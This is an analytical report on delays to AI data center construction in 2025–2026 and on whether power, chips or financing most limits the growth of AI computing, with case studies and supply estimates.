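| SynMax, September 2025 | 35 GW due in 2025 and 2026 | Over 8 GW faces delay |
| SynMax, January 2026 | 22.6 GW due in 2026 | At least 4 GW will miss the year |
| Sightline, February 2026 | 16 GW due in 2026, worldwide | 30 to 50% will miss the year |
| SynMax, spring 2026 | Projects due in 2026 | About 40% are over three months late |
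| Jefferies, June 2026 | 24 GW due in 2026 | 12 GW is under construction |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | Its own forecast for the end of 2026 | Changed by 1% to 5% |

### Late compared with what?

Most of the disagreement arises because firms measure lateness against different totals. Suppose developers announce 24 GW for a year, as in Jefferies' count, and 12 GW of it is under construction. Suppose also that 15 GW has financing and that 11 GW opens by December.

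| Compared with | Total | Share that is late |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | 24 GW | 54% |
| Financed capacity | 15 GW | 27% |
| Capacity under construction | 12 GW | 8% |
| A forecast that ignored doubtful projects from the start | 11 GW | 0% |

All four percentages describe the same year. Sightline's forecast is similar to the first row, and SemiAnalysis's is similar to the last. SemiAnalysis considers a project fairly safe once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power source and the necessary permits. It usually places projects without them in 2028 or later, even if their developers announce an earlier date.

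SynMax's estimates also measure delay differently. Its January estimate implied that about 18 percent of the gigawatts due in 2026 would slip past the end of the year, while its spring figure was 40 percent of projects. A data center due in June that opens in October is late by the second measure but not the first.

Sightline very likely underestimated how much capacity was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States, and Jefferies found more than twice that amount due in 2026. *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, by the property company JLL, gives 28 GW for sites that owners were building for their own use in mid-2026, though many of these will open in later years. Sightline also seems to have missed some of the data centers that opened in 2025. According to BTW Media, Jefferies put that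 year's total at 8.9 GW, about 50% more than Sightline did.

But SemiAnalysis's 1 percent measures how much a forecast changed, not the share of projects that are late, and the forecast already allowed for missed dates. If the forecast covers all capacity in operation at the end of 2026, including older sites, the change would be more than 1 percent of the capacity added that year.

We also can't tell from a steady forecast how much a lack of power is holding AI back. If SemiAnalysis assumed from the beginning that utilities would deliver power late, it would not have had to revise its forecast when they did. To measure the effect, we would need to know how much companies would have built with ample power, which none of these forecasters has estimated.

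All three firms sell their data, so each has a reason to make the others' public figures look unreliable. Sightline Climate (2026) names utilities and energy investors among its clients. SynMax offered a product demonstration after its account of the *Financial Times* story, and SemiAnalysis also used its reply to advertise its paid forecasts.

### The outlook at the end of 2026

Later reports did not settle the dispute. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) described an estimate by the firm Currence. The estimate isn't independent support for Sightline, because its figures (777 projects, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction) match Sightline's from February.

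*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported in late September that Goldman Sachs predicted only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity would come online. This figure is again a share of plans. A full count of what opened in 2026 won't be available until the year is over.

Delays could be more common in 2027. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) said several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but about 4.5 GW of capacity had moved to late 2027. Half of the projects first due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months before they were due. Many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared their land that far in advance. Jefferies found that substantial construction had not begun on as much as 80 percent of the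 capacity planned for 2027 and 2028.

Those figures don't point to a collapse in building. According to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge*, JLL counted more than 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026, and only 1 percent of existing space was vacant. Far more capacity is planned but not yet being built. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* puts all disclosed US plans at 331 GW in early 2026, of which 32 percent had passed the permitting stage.

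### What makes them late

Few late projects have a single cause. The table shows which of the main causes come from a shortage of energy or of the equipment that supplies it.

| Cause | How it delays a site | Energy shortage? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The utility can't deliver power for years | Yes |
| Generating equipment | Turbines or engines arrive late | Yes |
| Gas pipeline | On-site generators have no fuel | Depends on why the pipeline is missing |
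| Permits | Officials take longer than planned, or refuse | Only if the permit is for power or fuel |
| Local opposition | Residents block a rezoning or demand hearings | No, but fear of higher power bills feeds it |
| Labor | Too few electricians and pipe fitters | No |
| Other equipment | Cooling or backup systems arrive late | No |
| Weather | Storms stop work or damage equipment | No |
| Unrealistic promises | The announced date was never possible | No |

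No firm appears to have published a breakdown of delayed data center capacity by cause. The nearest thing is AlixPartners' *Data Center Market Pulse Check* (2026), a July survey of more than 400 executives in North America, Europe and the Middle East. They expected 66 percent of data center projects to face delays, and attributed this more to the difficulty of coordinating materials, labor and design changes than to any one shortage. This explanation is an opinion, and AlixPartners is a consultancy that advises on such problems, but it fits the individual cases well.

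Wang told Latitude Media (2026) that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. These developers may plan badly, or power may be scarce and established companies may have claimed it first. Sightline's finding that developers who had secured power and equipment early were opening sites quickly fits the second explanation. Both are probably true, but the data can't show how much each contributes to the delays.

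Labor shortages are also hard to measure. Construction executives told the *Financial Times* that the OpenAI sites in Texas lacked specialist workers. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by a company that sells data center services, puts the shortage at 439,000 workers, but that figure covers the whole construction industry. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that cloud companies are paying inflated wages and housing workers on site in Abilene, Texas. Some companies now buy prefabricated sections, which need fewer skilled workers on site. A shortage of electricians can also delay power supply, because substations and power plants need them too.

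Some electrical parts are scarce enough to hold up much larger equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite a quoted wait of three to five years for one component of large transformers, a bushing made by the German company Reinhausen. Waits for complete units seem to be shorter in many cases. The Tribune reported that the research firm Bernstein put the wait for high-voltage transformers and switchgear at 80 to 100 weeks and expected the backlog of delayed projects to clear after 2027.

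Unrealistic promises may explain much of the announced capacity that fails to appear. In June 2025, APR Energy proposed a 400 MW campus in Texas whose first phase would start in early 2026, but it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Fermi, which is planning a much larger Texas site, aimed to have 1.1 GW running by the end of 2026 but later told investors it would miss that target. It still had no main tenant in April, and the research firm Cleanview estimated that its first buildings could not open before May 2027 even if it found one that month, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026).

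Customers can also change their minds. OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW but gave up after disputes about financing and repeated changes in OpenAI's forecast of its needs, according to Sightline Climate. Winter weather had damaged the site's liquid cooling in January 2026 and shut its data centers for a few days.

### Two ordinary delays

The cloud company Nebius has a 300 MW site in Vineland, New Jersey, which SynMax (2026) lists as six units of 50 MW. Its builder, DataOne, had never completed a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne promised to deliver the first phase in about four months by making large parts of the building in factories. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared the promises with satellite images.

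| Capacity | Promised for | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Missed, with about 25 MW running in mid-December |

In June 2025, DataOne moved the first delivery to August after late shipments from a few suppliers delayed it by about two months. In September an executive said that the 50 MW building was almost ready, but only half of the cooling machines were going onto the roof. The shell went up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work inside took much longer. The building still took only 10 or 11 months, which is fast for the industry. It was late mainly because the original date was ambitious, and nothing in this account suggests it was waiting for electricity.

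Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, had a wider mix of problems. In late 2024 the company expected to start handing over space to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by mid-2025. It then agreed to enlarge Denton by 70 MW and reported trouble with permits, which it said it had resolved. Nvidia's new GB200 chips also required design changes. At that point, Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. In mid-2025 it reported further delays from weather and construction.

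SemiAnalysis suspects that a transformer explosion added to the delay at CoreWeave's Denton site. A satellite image from October 29, 2025, showed several buildings there without cooling machines, so the site could not meet its year-end target. SemiAnalysis warned its clients that CoreWeave would have less computing capacity than planned. But other CoreWeave sites were on schedule, and SemiAnalysis still expected the company to reach its overall target of 1.7 GW by the end of 2026.

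### A campus without a pipeline

Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, has a much longer delay, which does involve power. The developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned to run it on on-site gas plants. Most of the account below comes from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who traced the project through public filings.

In September 2025, a company that is probably an Oracle subsidiary signed a contract for gas from a new pipeline, starting on August 15, 2026. In November the project applied for air permits for two separate plants, promising to keep each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. State officials replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that the promised limits were too close to the threshold to enforce.

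The project had not secured its turbines either. One application proposed 34, from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and applied to use fuel cells instead, which would emit only about 37 tons a year.

The fuel cells needed the same pipeline, which also ran into problems. Its owner, Transwestern, had asked FERC for a fast approval in January. In March the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC's own staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. Transwestern missed a May 13 deadline to resolve the objection, and two days later FERC opened a full review. FERC asked for alternative routes that would avoid state land, but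 Transwestern said in sworn filings that none was workable.

Oracle told investors on June 10 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expected no power there until 2029. In July the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the pipeline again, citing environmental concerns and low revenue for the state (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The state's attorney general then called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

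By October Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). The pipeline would carry 400,000 MMBtu a day, enough for about 2.4 to 2.8 GW of fuel cells. A tanker truck of liquefied gas holds roughly 800 MMBtu, so replacing the pipeline would take about 500 trucks a day. Trucks could supply a first phase of 100 MW, which would need only about 20 a day, but could not realistically supply the whole campus.

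### An energy limit or a regulatory one?

The campus would use about 0.3 percent of the gas that the United States produces, and gas in the Permian Basin, which New Mexico shares with Texas, has at times been almost worthless. A permit would bring the opening closer but more drilling would not, so regulation limits how soon the campus can first get power.

Even with an approved pipeline, Oracle would probably have had to open the campus in stages or find other generators, because the full campus would need more fuel cells than Bloom Energy aimed to be able to make in a year by the end of 2026. The project also needs a new pipeline only because it plans to make its own power, so the same objections would not have delayed it at a site with a prompt grid connection.

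Oracle's choices made the delay worse. The project applied for its air permits and its pipeline under the quicker of two procedures, and officials objected both times. A less hurried company might have chosen a site beside an existing pipeline with spare capacity. The officials were also weighing real harm to the state's land and air, so neither an energy shortage nor red tape fully explains the delay.

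Turbine shortages and permit delays need different remedies. New turbine factories take years to build and affect every buyer, while an agency can in principle approve a pipeline in a day. But approvals are harder to predict than factory construction, and a company can't lawfully buy a permit, although it can pay more to get a turbine sooner. Many transmission lines need similar approvals, so part of what people call a power shortage is a lack of permission to build.

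### How much has local opposition stopped?

The figures for local opposition are large but hard to convert into an amount of power. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 data center projects, together worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026 (reported in Fortune, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

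The $130 billion in projects that opposition has delayed or cancelled represents roughly 16 GW of capacity at most. This estimate is based on a 1.2 GW campus that will cost more than $10 billion, for which CloudBurst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, has approval. The total could be less than half that if some of the project values include chips, which cost more than the buildings. The capacity that opposition has stopped for good is smaller, because the $130 billion includes projects that were only delayed.

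Very little of the blocked capacity was going to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most of the blocked projects had ordered no equipment and had no agreement to connect to the grid. In one typical case, developers withdrew a $1 billion proposal in a Michigan township in December 2025 after months of protest over water, electricity and secrecy. The township then paused new applications for six months. Developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw first and apply somewhere else, so a canceled site doesn't always mean less computing.

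Large companies also work to prevent opposition. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, then leased it to the city for $10 a year.

Moratoriums, which pause new building permits, have stopped even less so far. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed them. Four Indiana counties had passed one, but none of them had a data center, and SemiAnalysis knew of only early plans there. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 MW of data center capacity planned.

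SemiAnalysis concludes that this opposition has removed almost no data center capacity from 2026. That is convincing, but it is much weaker evidence about 2029. A data center can take more than four years to open after the land is bought, so a county that refuses a site now affects computing at the end of the decade. Opposition could also spread to places where companies build far more data centers. The Texas governor's audit, which paused new grid approvals in August, affects much more planned capacity than the Indiana and Maine measures combined.

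The November 2026 elections came too late to affect that year's data center openings, but they could change what gets built next. Candidates from both parties campaigned on utility bills and blamed data centers for them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Local results may matter more than the Democratic victory in Congress, because states and counties control zoning and most air permits.

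New Mexico will be an early test. Garcia Richard has reached the limit of two consecutive terms, so a new land commissioner takes office in January 2027 and could reconsider the pipeline. If FERC, the federal regulator, approves the pipeline after its full review, Transwestern can also ask a court for the right to cross state land despite the state's refusal. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 2021 in a case about a pipeline in New Jersey.

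## Are chips or money scarcer than power?

In 2025, Microsoft had more trouble finding buildings with power than finding chips. During 2026, chips and memory became at least as scarce as power across the industry, while a lack of money held back mainly smaller companies. From 2027, chip supply may well determine how fast AI grows industry-wide, even though many individual sites will still be waiting for power.

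### How to tell the limits apart

Each kind of shortage leaves something different unused.

| If the limit is | Chips | Buildings with power |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Wait in storage | Sell at a premium |
| Chips | Sell out or rise in price | Wait for chips |
| Money | Go unsold | Go unsold |

Chips in storage are weaker evidence of a power shortage than they seem, because installation also takes time. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that some cloud companies need six months to get new GPUs running. He added that technicians have to remove or reconnect about 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installing them.

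High GPU rents show that computing is scarce and that customers have money, but not whether chips or power is in short supply. The rent covers both, so it rises when either is scarce. Patel reported that AI companies had signed two- to three-year contracts to rent Nvidia's H100 at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chip costs its owner only about $1.40 an hour. He argued that the H100 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 if factories could make unlimited numbers of newer chips.

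### The signs in 2025 and 2026

The evidence from 2025 mostly suggests that the shortage was of power and buildings. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on an investor call that October that for the past few years the company had not been short of chips but "short the space or the power" to install them. Within days, the press reported the chief executive's remark about having chips he couldn't plug in.

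But chips for 2026 were already running out. According to Patel, Google asked the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for more chips late in 2025, and TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for the next year. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong, but TSMC itself also said in 2026 that there was a shortage.

Google also provides the clearest reported case of data center space that had power but lacked chips. In March 2026, Patel said the company had too few of its own AI processors, called TPUs, to fill its data centers and was installing many Nvidia GPUs instead. Because Google did not leave the space empty, the shortage affected which chips it used more than how much computing the world had.

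Few other data center halls with power seem to have stood empty. JLL's 1 percent vacancy rate for North America is consistent with this, but it counts only unleased space, so it excludes any leased hall whose tenant is still waiting for chips.

Component prices are stronger evidence that chips became scarcer. In April 2026, Microsoft expected to invest about $190 billion during the year, including about $25 billion because of higher component prices. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the price of Babcock & Wilcox's boiler plant, $25 billion would buy about 12 GW of generating capacity.

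Late in the year, some evidence still suggested that power or buildings were in short supply. Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Those companies may have lacked power, but they may also have lacked electricians or chips.

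Nvidia has also started to secure powered sites. In August 2026, it announced that it had obtained the land, power and buildings for a campus in Ohio, according to tokenandoai's *Intelligence collateralised inside*. OpenAI will lease the campus, whose 8 GW of capacity will arrive in phases from 2028. Nvidia may want to keep rival chips out, but it would have less reason to secure the site if it expected powered buildings to be plentiful in 2028.

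Money was not scarcer than power in either year, at least for the large companies. When Microsoft brought new data center capacity online sooner than planned in the spring of 2026, customers bought it quickly. TSMC sold all the advanced chips it could make.

### What the companies say

Companies discuss their limits with investors every quarter. Microsoft has been the most specific, so the table lists its statements from each quarter, along with what the others said in late 2025. The Google and Meta statements appear in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an article on the chip shortage.

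| Date | Company | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Space or power, rather than chips |
| October 2025 | Amazon | Perhaps power, with chips possibly next |
| October 2025 | Google | Computing capacity, through 2026 |
| October 2025 | Meta | Computing capacity |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Many inputs at once, all of them solvable |
| January 2026 | Microsoft | Computing capacity, which it was rationing |
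| April 2026 | Microsoft | Computing capacity, at least through 2026 |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Computing capacity, with component prices up |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Computing capacity, with some deliveries late |

After October 2025, Microsoft spoke mostly of "capacity", which covers power, buildings and chips. The change in wording would make sense if the company had become short of several of these at once. It also makes the later statements much less useful for deciding which shortage mattered most.

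In October 2025, Microsoft expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026. By April 2026, it had extended that to at least the end of the year. Hood said, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," and explained that demand had grown faster than planned.

In January 2026, Hood told investors that Microsoft gave new computing capacity first to its own Copilot assistants, then to its researchers, and then gave what remained to customers of its cloud service, Azure. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in *The Next Web* in July, describes the same order of priority. Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent, instead of 39, if it had received all the GPUs that arrived in the second half of 2025. The shortage was therefore costing Azure some sales, but not many.

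All these speakers have something to gain. Cloud companies that blame a lack of supply reassure investors that customers want what they are building. Nvidia benefits if its customers believe they can find power, because they will keep ordering chips.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that chips, not power, were in short supply, according to Stratechery. Wei had a reason to play down power shortages, since TSMC's investors would worry about new factories if the chips might sit in storage for lack of power. But admitting that TSMC can't meet demand encourages customers to try its competitors, which makes his statement more credible than a boast about sales.

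### How fast can chip production grow?

An AI chip combines processors with memory, and either part can be scarce. TSMC makes the processors on silicon discs called wafers. It uses its 3-nanometer (3nm) process for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, and some of Amazon's AI chips. TSMC's 3nm output had reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026 but still fell short of demand, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026).

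The processors then need advanced packaging, which mounts them beside their memory on a shared base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is made of stacked DRAM chips and can feed data to the processor very quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it.

Chip factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, for $300 million to $400 million each.

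The table's packaging figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter that summarizes Asian press reports. The figures for memory and EUV machines come from Patel.

| Input | Volume in 2026 | Expansion | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm wafers | Up to 175,000 a month | A new factory takes two to three years | Stable |
| CoWoS packaging | About 130,000 wafers a month by December | 260,000 a month planned by 2028 | Not published |
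| DRAM for AI | About 170,000 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips | Limited by new factories | Rising steeply |
| EUV machines | About 70 a year | 80 in 2027, just over 100 by 2030 | Rising with performance |

The shortage is more severe than TSMC's stable prices suggest. Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for a long time but would not raise prices (Morales, 2026, *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*). TSMC instead decides who gets the wafers. Patel said Nvidia received most of the 3nm supply partly because it placed binding orders before Google and Amazon did. Memory makers have raised prices, and in March Patel expected memory prices to double or triple again.

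TSMC says it is expanding as fast as it can. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," Wei said at a news conference in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, he described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wafers and packaging were both still short in September, when Amazon obtained more 3nm capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

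TSMC's plan to double packaging capacity in about two years means growth of roughly 40 percent a year, which is slower than the recent growth in AI computing. In mid-2026, the number of AI chips in data centers was doubling about every nine months. Other packaging companies can take some of the work, and newer chips do more per package, but the number of chips can't keep doubling that quickly unless packaging grows much faster than TSMC plans.

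### Chip output in gigawatts

Patel's figures make it possible to compare chip output with power supply. Enough Rubin chips for 1 GW of computing equipment take about 55,000 3nm wafers. TSMC's output of 175,000 wafers a month is 2.1 million a year, so:

2,100,000 ÷ 55,000 = 38 GW a year

That is the most the 3nm wafers could supply if all of them went into AI systems like Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to have about 70 percent of the wafers in 2027, enough for 27 GW. Amazon and Google will use some of the rest for AI, so a reasonable estimate for the total is about 30 GW. Cooling and electrical losses would raise the power needed at the sites by 20 to 30 percent, to between 36 and 39 GW.

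SemiAnalysis's forecast implies that the United States will add about 37 GW of data centers in 2027. Patel says over 70 percent of AI data centers are in the United States. If the same share of new ones is built there, the world will add about 52 GW that year.

| 2027, worldwide | Computing equipment |
|---|---|
| 3nm AI chips, at mid-2026 output | About 30 GW |
| New data centers, on SemiAnalysis's forecast | About 52 GW |

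On these figures, chips would be the tighter limit in 2027 unless more than two fifths of the data centers were late. The real gap is probably smaller, because TSMC will raise its 3nm output, factories will still make some AI chips with older processes, and part of the new space will hold ordinary servers. The SemiAnalysis forecast also depends on companies being able to build a great many on-site generators. If most of those arrived late, power would remain the tighter limit.

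A similar calculation for 2026 would prove little, because Patel's estimate of 20 to 30 GW added worldwide that year counts only computing that had both chips and power. It doesn't show how much more would have been added if either had been plentiful.

### Patel's case for chips

In the March interview, Patel argued that the main bottleneck was moving back from power to chips and would stay there through 2030. He said that a data center can be built in less than a year, and that Amazon has built some in eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. The AI industry also used to gain capacity by taking over production lines that served phones and personal computers. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so much less of that capacity is left to take over.

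Patel expects the shortage to reach ASML's machines by 2028 or 2029. The calculation starts with the number of times a machine must expose wafers to light:

- A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 3nm wafers with about 20 exposures each, or 1.1 million exposures.
- Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year.
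- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these machines. With ASML's planned output, they would have about 700 by the end of 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

Most forecasts fall below that ceiling. If the United States adds 84 GW in 2030 and keeps its 70 percent share, the world will add 120 GW, which would use 60 percent of the EUV machines. The machines would therefore limit AI only if more than 40 percent of them were making chips for phones, computers and other products. Patel also leaves out future improvements in the machines' speed, although he says their capabilities have more than doubled over time. Factories and memory look more likely than EUV machines to run short first.

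The argument about lead times is stronger. ASML and its suppliers, like turbine makers, have expanded cautiously after earlier booms and busts. An AI company can replace a large turbine with smaller generators, but no other company sells a machine that can replace ASML's. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the whole data center. AI companies could easily pay more for the machines, but ASML and its suppliers would still need years to increase production.

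Patel may be too confident about power. He said in March that data centers had ordered hundreds of gigawatts of gas-fired equipment, but his company counted only 75 GW of firm orders in September. The larger figure may include reservations and less certain plans. Although he thinks chips will be scarcest, he also called labor a "humongous constraint" on building data centers.

### Is there enough money?

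Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers, Herrera reported. Microsoft's forecast for its own spending fell from $190 billion in April to about $170 billion in October, but about $15 billion of the drop came from a change in how it accounts for leases.

Large companies can no longer rely on cash from their existing businesses to pay for this growth. Infrastructure spending by the big four and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, and their operating cash flow 23 percent, according to an Epoch AI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Meta reported in October that its quarterly cash flow after investment had turned negative, but Microsoft expected its own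 to remain positive through June 2027.

Companies can borrow the difference if lenders trust them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published in August, tested this with Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt linked to the program:

- **Chips.** Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying.
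- **Buildings.** Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers. Google offered similar support in case Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, stopped paying.

Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt with Broadcom's support. They wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without that support, partly because other lenders would be repaid first. So some investors would take the risk of lending against Anthropic's payments, but they charged more.

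Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading AI companies. Its case study supports that well for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. It is weaker evidence for companies that are growing slowly or have no rich supplier to guarantee their debts. Executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, discussed these problems on a panel run by The Information, which described capital, not computing, as the main bottleneck. That may be true for such companies, because they have to borrow before they can order chips.

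Anthropic's spending on computing has grown along with its revenue. In March, Patel estimated that it had 2 to 2.5 GW of computing capacity and could reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026. At a yearly rent of $10 billion per gigawatt, that would raise its annual computing bill from $20–25 billion to $50–60 billion. Herrera reported that Anthropic has also committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. That averages almost $7 billion a year.

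Leading AI companies can grow this quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can last only a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production, and AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Money could become the limit later in the decade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, the 84 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2030 would cost $4.2 trillion, about six times what the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026. Investors would pay that only if AI revenue had grown enormously by then. Otherwise, companies would cancel data centers, which would eliminate much of the power shortage.

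### What China shows

In China, chips are scarcer than power, the reverse of what American executives describe. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to OpenAI's 2025 letter to the White House. About 357 GW of that was solar and wind. If the solar and wind are counted at PJM's accreditation rates and the rest at 80 percent, China added about 120 GW of dependable capacity, roughly eight times what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in a year.

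China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, because the US restricts sales of the best AI chips to China and it can't buy ASML's EUV machines. In June 2025, a US Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other analysts gave higher estimates, but Nvidia was selling millions. Patel thinks China may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade.

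The result is a large gap in computing power between the United States and China. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the computing power it counted was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The survey covered only part of the world's AI computing, and companies can keep large clusters secret, so the true shares could be quite different.

Plentiful electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. It helps Chinese companies a little, since they can run larger numbers of less efficient chips without worrying as much about power, but they still have to get the chips.

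The comparison is weak evidence about whether power limits the United States, which can buy the chips that China can't but could still lack the power to run them. China does show that a large economy can add power plants many times faster than the United States does. But it had reasons to build them long before AI, because its electricity demand had been growing quickly for decades while American demand was flat.

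### Can the work move abroad?

Moving data centers abroad could reduce the effect of an American power shortage, because users rarely care where a model runs and companies can train models far from their customers. Patel said AI data centers were growing much faster than before in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Microsoft's Hood told investors in January that the company needed to add capacity around the world.

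If the United States adds 20 GW of AI data centers in a year, and that is 70 percent of the world's new capacity, other countries add about 8.6 GW. If power problems then block a fifth of the American total, or 4 GW, other countries would have to build almost 50 percent more than they had planned to replace it. They could probably do that over several years, but not within one, because foreign sites also need land, grid connections and construction workers.

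Companies that built data centers abroad would still face some of the bottlenecks they face in the United States. Buyers everywhere order turbines from the same few manufacturers, so a gas plant in Malaysia can wait in the same queue as one in Ohio. Exports of advanced chips may require US government approval, and some customers want their data kept in their own country. The war with Iran has put data centers at risk in the Gulf states, which had looked like an obvious alternative because of their cheap gas and large investment funds.

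Companies can also move part of the construction work abroad instead of the whole data center. Patel expects factories in Asia to assemble large sections with the power and cooling equipment already connected, then ship them to American sites. This would reduce the need for electricians and plumbers in the United States, but the finished data center would still need power there.

Whether building data centers abroad increases the world's computing depends on which input is scarce. If chips are sitting unused in American warehouses, a powered building in another country lets them run sooner. If every chip already has a powered site, building abroad only changes where the chips run. The United States could then lose some of its share of AI computing without any delay to AI as a whole.

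## How far would a power shortage set back AI capability?

If all new data centers got their power a year late, AI capability would be delayed by perhaps only four to six months, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If the power supply grew more slowly for several years, the delay would be longer and would increase each year. How fast it increased would depend mainly on how much computing researchers need to find better algorithms.

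### The formula

Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the calculations, it has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. The growth of effective compute is therefore:

Growth in effective compute = growth in power capacity × growth in computing per watt × growth in algorithmic efficiency

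Each term is a yearly multiple, so a value of 2 means doubling every year. Epoch AI measured the first two for *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The power needed to train a leading model has multiplied by 2.2 each year. The best AI chips have become 40 percent more efficient each year, while a broader set of chips used in machine learning has improved by 26 percent a year.

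Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that it grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, in line with earlier research. But these estimates all rest on limited data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that different statistical assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

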